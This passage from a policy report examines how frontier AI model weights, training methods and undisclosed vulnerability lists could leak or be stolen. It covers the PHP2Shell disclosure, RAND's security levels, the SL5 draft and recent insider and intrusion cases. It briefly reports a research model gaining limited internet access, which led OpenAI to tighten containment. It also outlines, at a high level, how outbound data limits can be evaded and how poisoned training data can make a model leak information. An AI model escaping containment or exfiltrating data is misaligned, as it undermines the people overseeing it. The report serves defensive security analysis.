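Shared suppliers can raise or lower the chance of at least one leak, but they make simultaneous leaks at several labs far more likely. If each lab's total risk stays at 5%, but 2 percentage points of it come from a single supplier whose failure would expose all four labs, the chance of at least one leak falls from 18.5% to about 13.5%, because some leaks that would have happened separately now happen together. But the chance that all four labs leak in the same year rises from about 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 50. If the shared supplier instead adds a 2% risk on top of each lab's existing 5%,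 the chance of at least one leak rises to 20.2%.

### How much each leak adds

A leak does less additional harm if the recipient would soon have had the same capability anyway. If a lab is two years ahead of everyone else, a thief who steals its weights gets the capability two years early. If an equally good model would be available to the thief elsewhere in three months, the theft gains only three months. Competition between labs can make leaks more likely while reducing the additional harm from each one.

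The illustrative example can be extended to show how the two effects might balance. If a lone lab has a 24-month lead and a 5% yearly risk of a leak, outsiders gain an expected 1.2 months of early access per year (5% of 24). With four labs at 5% each and a 6-month lead over outsiders, the figure is almost the same, at 1.1 months. If rushing raises each lab's risk to 10%, it rises to 2.1 months, which is worse than with the lone lab. If the lead then shrinks to 3 months, it falls to 1.0. This assumes that only the first leak matters and that each month of early access does the same harm.

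Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's models in 2026 depended on the skill. GPT-5.5 roughly matched it on simulated network attacks within weeks, but OpenAI may have needed up to five months to match it at writing exploits for a hardened browser engine. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. If that result holds generally for finding flaws, a thief who wanted only that ability had little reason to steal Mythos Preview.

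However, a close race between closed labs does not by itself give criminals anything. If OpenAI matches Anthropic and both protect their weights, a criminal still has to get past one lab's safeguards to misuse either model. A leak does more harm the longer the recipient would otherwise have waited for a similar model. For criminals, that wait is usually the time open-weight models take to catch up, which is a matter of months. For a foreign government with its own AI industry, it is the time its labs would need to catch up. Competition lowers the harm from a leak only to the extent that it shortens these delays.

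A lead of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that is six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. The first months after a new model appears may be especially dangerous, because defenders have not yet used it to find and fix their own flaws. A model with a short lead may therefore still be worth stealing, and the expected months of early access do not fully measure the harm.

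### Whether a race also speeds defence

Supporters of rapid development can cite benefits for defenders. Project Glasswing has found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. A lab with no rival might have released its model to fewer defenders or charged more for it. A second lab's model may also find flaws that the first missed.

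Rapid progress also makes it cheaper to test a network by attacking it. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, cut both figures by more than 60%. IAPS notes that such professional tests are too expensive for many organisations and require scarce experts. A hospital that cannot afford a human team might be able to pay for a model, though it would still need someone to fix what the model found.

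Defenders already find flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic has said that the bottleneck has shifted from finding flaws to patching them. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared interrupting operations. In April, Project Glasswing also appeared to leave out major makers of such equipment, including Siemens and Rockwell.

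Attackers seem to be getting faster at exploiting published flaws. IAPS reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years for 2018 to 23 days for 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These figures exaggerate the trend, because a flaw disclosed in early 2026 could count toward the April average only if somebody exploited it within weeks, while the 2018 average includes flaws that took years to be exploited. A decline is still plausible, since models can now turn a published fix into an exploit within hours.

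A race also shortens the period in which only defenders have a new model. Anthropic expected its rivals to need at least six months to catch up, which would have given Glasswing's members time to fix many flaws, but GPT-5.5 removed much of that lead within weeks. In May, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using a frontier model to discover a zero-day, write an exploit for it and use it in an attack, according to The Next Web. The flaw let the attacker bypass two-factor authentication.

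A race between labs probably benefits mainly the users of products that update themselves. Firefox users can receive a fix without doing anything, so finding vulnerabilities faster makes most of them safer. A water company that patches four times a year gains much less, because attackers can learn from each published fix how to exploit a flaw that may stay open in the company's systems for months.

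## Unpatched flaws that AI labs have found and not yet disclosed

AI labs and their partners now hold lists of serious unpatched flaws. These lists resemble the collections that the NSA and CIA lost more than anything else a lab could leak. Labs intend to report each flaw, whereas an agency may keep one secret for years, so each flaw on a lab's list should lose most of its value within months, though the models keep finding new ones.

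### What is on the lists

Project Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 high-severity flaws does not distinguish fixed flaws from unfixed ones. In May, Anthropic gave a breakdown for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported about 23,000 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Many of those reports were probably only weeks old, so the share fixed has probably risen since.

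A thief might also want the 4,450 unchecked flaws, since someone with a capable model could check them. If reviewers confirmed them at the same rate as the flaws already checked, about 2,800 would prove serious.

Outside reviewers, Glasswing's members and the maintainers also hold parts of the list, so even strong security at a lab fully protects only the entries it has not yet shared. Intruders have gained access to software makers' records of flaws before. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that someone had broken into a privileged account on its bug tracker and read reports of 53 severe flaws. Mozilla believed the intruder had used at least one against Firefox users. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in 2013.

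### The backlog at maintainers

PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites, shows why fixes lag. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles its security reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) counts 15 flaws published between 1 July and mid-October. In the same period, the team closed 106 other reports because they described no vulnerability, duplicated an earlier report or could not be reproduced, and it still had a backlog.

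AI tools have made reports much easier to write. But ruling out a crash that does not reproduce takes the team as long as confirming a real flaw, so useless reports delay useful ones. Many open-source projects rely on GitHub to review their security notices and assign catalogue numbers, which now takes weeks for some notices. PHP avoids that queue by assigning its own numbers.

The team also uses AI to sort reports. OpenAI gave the team Daybreak Red, a restricted service for approved defenders, which helps test whether a reported exploit works and group reports with the same cause. A person still decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds part of this work, hired another developer for a short term in September (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). His job is to fix weaknesses that don't meet the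 project's definition of a vulnerability, partly so that nobody reports them again.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and gives them time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes. It usually runs as follows:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and sends the maintainer a private report, often with a working exploit.
2. The finder sets a deadline, after which it will publish whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero team made 90 days the usual period.
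3. The maintainer reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a fix.
4. If other companies distribute the software, the maintainer sends them the fix in advance. They agree to an embargo, a promise to say nothing until a set time.
5. Everyone publishes at that time, and the patch gap begins.

At first only the finder and a few maintainers know about the flaw. Telling hosting companies and operating-system vendors before the fix is public can add hundreds of people, any of whom might hint at the flaw or publish it too early. PHP can't easily skip this step, because these companies package the language for their own users. A fix therefore takes longer to reach a server than a browser update takes to reach a laptop, as Barnes (2026) notes in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*.

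A disclosure deadline stops a maintainer from ignoring a report, but it can also force publication of the flaw before a difficult fix is ready. When one small team receives dozens of serious reports from a model at once, the deadlines also fall at the same time.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of related flaws that PHP fixed on 21 October 2026. In the first, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common server setup, an attacker could trigger this without logging in and before any of the website's own code ran. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request.

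A PHP developer had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody then knew how to use it to run code, and that every proposed fix broke something else. The security team worked by consensus and could not choose a fix, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP on 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cyber models. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. The PHP project had also scanned its code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the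 PHP Foundation does not credit that scan with finding the attack.

The fix came 71 days after the first report, within the usual 90 days. By then, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to Foundation board member Nils Adermann, quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

Word of the flaw had begun to leak on 16 October, when one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his company found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt. It received the full details on 17 October. The same day, somebody tried a PHP2Shell exploit on one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. In a statement reproduced in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon said it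 could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared online. One person who posted them on the forum Hacker News had heard of them from a contact and did not know about the embargo (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake. The firm deleted it, but copies circulated and sped up other people's attempts to write exploits (Greig 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP brought the release forward by a day but could not release the fix any earlier because distributors were still packaging it.

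Chainguard published fixed versions at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours early, and attackers could study them to locate the flaws. Lorenc says several vendors had confirmed exploits in use, but Adermann replies that they had seen only failed attempts.

Both sides accepted that real attacks could justify an early release. PHP had reserved the right to release early if that happened, as Redmond (2026) notes in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. The two sides disagreed about what counted as an attack, and Amazon's records partly support each of them. Several groups apparently tried exploits in the hours before the release, but Amazon did not know whether any would have worked on a real server.

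Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution that day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release, but known successes were few. On 24 October a honeypot run by an employee of the AI company Perplexity recorded the first confirmed case of an attacker running code. The security firm Dream later described an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that took full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with an exploit for the operating system's kernel.

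*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't answer this, because the precautions may have prevented others. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks the embargo largely held and probably kept many servers safe, but he also calls the outcome lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. The computer scientist Steve Bagley has explained that an attack depends on reaching the same slot on a server twice. This is feasible on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. A flaw that was easier to exploit and leaked five days early could have done far more damage.

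Many servers will stay vulnerable. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 on versions too old to receive the official fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which remained after an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

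### How often two parties find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until an attacker also finds it. Two studies from 2017 measured how often two parties independently find the same flaw, known as rediscovery, and reached quite different rates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had gathered from 2002 to 2016. It estimated that other people find and publish about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after their flaws were discovered. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It concluded that 15% to 20% had a second finder within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% after 90 days.

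The studies counted different events. RAND counted a second finder only if the flaw became public, so it missed anyone who kept the flaw secret. The private group's exploits also came from skilled specialists, who may have chosen flaws that others would struggle to find. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to software makers, whose products attract many researchers, partly because the makers pay rewards. The easiest flaws attract the most duplicates. RAND's figure is therefore a reasonable minimum for an agency's collection, while the higher figure from Herr and colleagues fits popular software that many people are searching.

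If a lab held 1,000 flaws for 90 days, other people would find and publish about 14 of them at RAND's rate, assuming that rate is spread evenly over the year. At the Android rate, others would find about 200.

AI should raise the rate at which separate parties find the same flaw. Models from different labs learn from much of the same public code and security writing, and their users point them at the same popular programs with similar instructions. The models are therefore likely to find many of the same flaws. The Next Web reports that some of the flaws Mythos Preview found had survived decades of human review, so a low rediscovery rate among human researchers may no longer keep even an old flaw hidden.

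The PHP2Shell flaws were more than ten years old, yet Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, and Chainguard found it within ten weeks. These discoveries were not fully independent, because Calif was working within OpenAI's own programme and Chainguard knew which software to search. But Chainguard's success also means that knowing which software is affected may be almost as useful to an attacker as knowing the details. No study has yet measured rediscovery among current models across many flaws.

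The more often attackers can find the same flaws with their own models, the more dangerous it is for a lab to delay disclosure, and the less attackers gain by stealing the lab's list. Theft is most useful to attackers who lack a good model or want flaws in code that few others can search.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both will finish switching their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, sooner than they had planned.

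The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and new, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard common in online finance.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure works poorly for weaknesses in algorithms. A maintainer can patch a flaw in PHP, but a weak algorithm has to be replaced in every product that uses it. That can take years, so disclosing the weakness after 90 days would expose most users. Secrecy also causes harm, because companies that do not know which algorithms are weak cannot decide which systems to change first.

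The announcement also lets every other capable lab know that there are weaknesses to find. Two companies found some independently, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. A third may find some before most users have switched, and it might not announce the result.

Telling the government first gives defenders of sensitive networks a head start. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards. But the NSA's job also includes breaking codes, and it could use the findings to read the traffic of anyone who has not yet replaced the weak algorithms. No public evidence shows whether it intends to.

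### Who decides

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies hold. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, and other agencies have days to state their interest. Officials from several departments weigh how many people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could yield. A review board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year.

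The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process has known weaknesses. The NSA runs its secretariat and is also a main user of the flaws, and the charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. The process also handles few flaws. The government disclosed 39 to makers in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its public report, which does not say how many it kept. By May, Anthropic had reported more than ten times as many as the government disclosed that year, all from a single scanning project.

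No comparable board reviews a lab's list of undisclosed flaws. Each lab decides what to disclose under its own policy, and American law does not generally require it to tell other developers about flaws in their software. A lab mostly has reason to disclose, because fixes are good publicity and a leak of an undisclosed flaw would be a scandal. But it might want to keep some flaws secret to test its next model, or to warn paying customers first.

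Government customers also complicate decisions about disclosure. If the NSA uses Mythos for offensive work, as the Financial Times reported, the agency may hold flaws that Anthropic's own scans also find. Anthropic would then make the agency's exploits useless by reporting those flaws, perhaps without knowing it. If Anthropic consulted the NSA before each report, the agency could ask it to wait, and the software's maker would have no way to know about the delay.

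## Theft of model weights and training methods

A stolen model can keep finding new software flaws, unlike a stolen list of unpatched ones. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which outsiders irreversibly obtained one of the most capable models of its time. The first involved a Meta model in 2023, and the arguable second involved a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both models were far less capable at hacking than today's. No theft of a current frontier model's weights is publicly known.

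### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied much of the vocabulary that labs now use to discuss weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and going around that system. The other five are AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (including bribery, extortion and sending a spy to apply for a job). Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Only a state could attempt others, such as a military takeover of a data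 centre.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A lab with excellent software security can still lose a model to an employee who takes a bribe, or to a thief who finds a second, poorly protected copy.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A lab at SL3, for example, could probably stop an attacker of the third class. The levels are cumulative, so the table lists only what each one adds.

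| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Attacker's rough resources | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, regular updates, standard cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
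| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, chips that keep data encrypted in memory, four independent layers |
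| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen. Public evidence cannot settle these disputes. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

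The attackers' budgets also date from before AI models could do much of the work. The SL2 attacker, with $10,000, could pay for about 60 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy network. A frontier lab should be much harder to attack than Zero Energy, and OpenAI's safeguards would hinder the attacker. But an attacker in any of these classes can probably do more now than RAND assumed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. A lab that met SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer be able to stop a criminal syndicate.

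### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the non-profit SL5 Task Force published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is intended to help labs become able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

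A lab that followed the draft would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" would hold the most dangerous models' weights and the machines that train and run them. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only software that the lab had tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively. They and their AI agents would experiment elsewhere on the network, so an attacker who hijacked an experiment would still have to break into the enclave.

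The rooms would follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against radio leaks and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two people with the lab's highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and anyone without it would need an escort. Sensitive operations on the weights would also require two people's approval. If Trenchant had had a similar rule, Peter Williams would have needed an accomplice to copy its exploits.

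The draft also calls for AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so that an attacker who controls the surrounding computer cannot read them. Current chips do not fully do this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial manufacturers do not design it to withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so labs have to ask for them long before they need them.

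SL5 would mainly protect unreleased models and do little for those already on sale. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research and gets most of its model's value from internal use. The public could not reach anything on the network they describe, so a lab would have to run its commercial models somewhere less protected.

Two of the draft's open questions could determine whether it is workable. Without government help, private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to catch a foreign agent. Encrypted links between distant sites may also be unable to withstand a state attacker, in which case labs would have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical drives. That might rule out training one model across several data centres.

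### Limiting outbound data

A model's weights are usually far larger than any data a lab needs to send out, so the lab can use hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave. The cap slows the theft of weights even if nobody notices it.

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, would take up 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy the weights in about 3 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take 13 days, which would give the lab much more time to detect the theft. To make the theft last a full year, the lab would have to cap the transfer rate at about 0.36 megabits per second.

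A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so a cap of 0.36 megabits per second still allows roughly 11,000 tokens per second, enough for a few hundred AI agents writing continuously. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by sending out only a model's results, without its intermediate reasoning.

A popular commercial service is much harder to protect this way. If it produces a trillion tokens a day, about 4 terabytes of text leaves the data centre daily, nearly three times the size of the model. A thief who could hide the weights in 1% of that traffic would finish in 35 days. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap works only if the model is much larger than its necessary outputs, and that labs otherwise need other controls. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while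 others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. The first group could be right about internal research and the second about a large public service.

An outbound limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out by hand. A pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive can hold the whole model. The SL5 draft requires encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the limit, so guards would regularly see drives leaving for legitimate reasons, which makes theft harder to spot. A limit on one enclave also does not protect a copy that the lab keeps elsewhere, for example with a cloud provider. A thief who can compress the weights to half their size can send them out under the limit in half the time.

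Small files can still be stolen quickly under a limit on outbound data rates. At 10 megabits per second, copying out a gigabyte of source code takes about 13 minutes. An intruder could also leave the weights in place, have the model write exploits, and steal those instead. The limit also does not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers the lab has sent to customers.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

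RAND extended its framework in July 2026 to cover what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) includes methods for designing and training a model, improving it after its main training, and running it efficiently. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power to match a leading lab, a disadvantage it could remove by stealing the leading lab's methods.

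A lab can keep weights on a small number of guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of dozens of people, many of whom need it to do their jobs. Even the most valuable insights can be small enough to leak despite any limit on outbound data. The attention mechanism, the central idea in the design of nearly all modern language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

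Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories as before. Six are new, and most of these are possible because people can see or hear an insight. A thief might question an employee at a conference, hire someone who has left, read a screen over a researcher's shoulder, or watch or listen from inside or outside the office. The sixth method is to poison the training data so that a model later leaks information it has learned. The 20 experts who took part considered human intelligence gathering the most serious threat. They judged some methods feasible for amateurs because these depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

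The main defence is to divide the knowledge into compartments so that few people know everything. RAND sets out five insight security levels, from ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker:

- **ISL1** adds little to ordinary good security, such as software that detects intrusions on important devices.
- **ISL2** restricts sensitive research to the teams that need it, and adds exit procedures for departing staff.
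- **ISL3** creates formal compartments with their own access lists. It also bans personal devices from AI research and monitors employees for unusual behaviour.
- **ISL4** uses encryption to separate compartments. Labs plant false information to trace leaks, review employees' publications and restrict their foreign travel.
- **ISL5** forbids anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. It also ends remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

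A thief needs chips, data and staff to use a stolen training method, so a ransomware gang would gain little from one except by selling it. A government with a strong AI industry could use it in several generations of models. Protecting the weights is therefore more urgent for a lab worried about criminals, while protecting training methods matters more against a rival state. The value of a secret method does not last indefinitely, because other labs may discover it themselves.

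Such thefts have already happened. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) cited a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents on chip design. She said most people regarded Google as a leader in security.

### What the labs promise and where they stand

Several labs have published policies that require stronger security as their models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL2 for a model that gives attackers substantial help with cyber operations, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 looks too low for a model that can write exploits, because it is not meant to stop insiders, and insiders took the tools of both the CIA and Trenchant.

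Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on outbound data and two-person approval for access to weights. The company aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy at the time did not require these controls to withstand sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

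OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that its strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI made these changes after a research model gained limited internet access, so their immediate purpose was containment. Cutting the connection also closes one route for theft, but outsiders cannot infer from this which of RAND's security levels OpenAI meets.

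The three labs above, along with Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, made a broader promise when they signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to guard their models against outside attackers and insiders. Meta declined to sign. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI advised on the SL5 draft, though according to the draft, the people it lists may not endorse all of it.

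Outsiders have little evidence against which to check these promises. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, while some remained at a much lower level. Her estimate was informal and is now a year and a half old. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* adds that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it. Thiergart co-leads the task force, so both assessments come from people who campaign for stronger security and have unusually close contact with the labs' security teams. If these assessments are roughly right, a determined state agency could probably steal the weights of most frontier models.

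### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company had found a recording device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The criminal complaint says that office cameras had recorded Alfozan near the conference room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. He also left a bag containing his identification and a second recording device in another room.

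The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that Alfozan had been charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or theft. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. He faces up to five years in prison.

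Prosecutors have pointed to links between Alfozan and the Saudi government. They say he was preparing to fly to Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026) and had been in contact with the Saudi royal family (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug in office*, 2026). They also say the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the airline cancelled the flight. His lawyer replied that the man who rebooked the tickets was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to return. The complaint does not explain what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings.

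OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A hidden microphone could have recorded executives discussing research plans, the kind of loss Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about, though it could not have captured weights. Alfozan worked on the product team, so the case also suggests that a lab has to monitor more than the few people with access to its weights. OpenAI found the device about two days after prosecutors believe he planted it.

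### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

The second October case involved outsiders. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) gives both companies' accounts. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not expose weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed the normal standards for security research.

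The two companies agree on the main facts, although both had reasons to slant their accounts, since a dramatic break-in advertises a security startup and embarrasses its target. Someone got into Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software, a route on both of RAND's lists, but did not get close to the weights. This is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights well separated from its office systems. The internal messages are more worrying because staff may discuss research methods in them, though neither company has said whether these messages included such discussions.

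The people who used Mythos Preview without authorisation likewise gained access to a running model and not to its weights.

### What security costs in a race

The first two levels place little burden on a lab, because they consist mostly of measures that any careful company would take. The higher levels change how people work. Thiergart said in 2025 that US security clearances were too slow for the AI industry, and that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Many of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens, which makes clearances even harder to obtain. Few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre.

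Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless made compartments the centre of their defence for insights, and their experts strongly agreed that they were needed. The experts did not really dispute that compartments slow research, but they differed on whether a given company's secrets justified the delay. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so the measure that best protects know-how may also slow its discovery the most.

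If stricter security slowed a lab's research by 10%, the lab would fall about five weeks further behind an otherwise equal rival each year. Some leads in 2026 lasted only weeks, so a delay of that length could decide which company is ahead. The lab would lose this time every year, even if no theft ever occurred.

A theft would threaten a lab's lead over its rivals, but much of the harm would fall on others, such as hospitals that criminals attack with the stolen model. A lab that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. Labs may also each wait for their rivals to improve security first.

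Labs can restrict access to weights with less disruption to research if researchers query and study a model through an interface that does not let them copy it. Many people can then work with the model while very few can reach the weights. RAND suggested this as a way to ease its experts' dispute over how many people should have access. Such an interface does little to protect knowledge of training methods, because researchers have to understand a method to improve it.

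### Compliance regimes

A common security rule could remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because rivals would have to take the same precautions. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such regimes need a capable authority, clear requirements, ways to check compliance, and penalties. When one of these was weak, more companies failed to comply and security gaps were more common. The study then compared three possible regimes for AI developers with an approach that relies on self-regulation.

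| Approach | What makes labs comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law, inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The wish to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Reputation, outside audits and a public register | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
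| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

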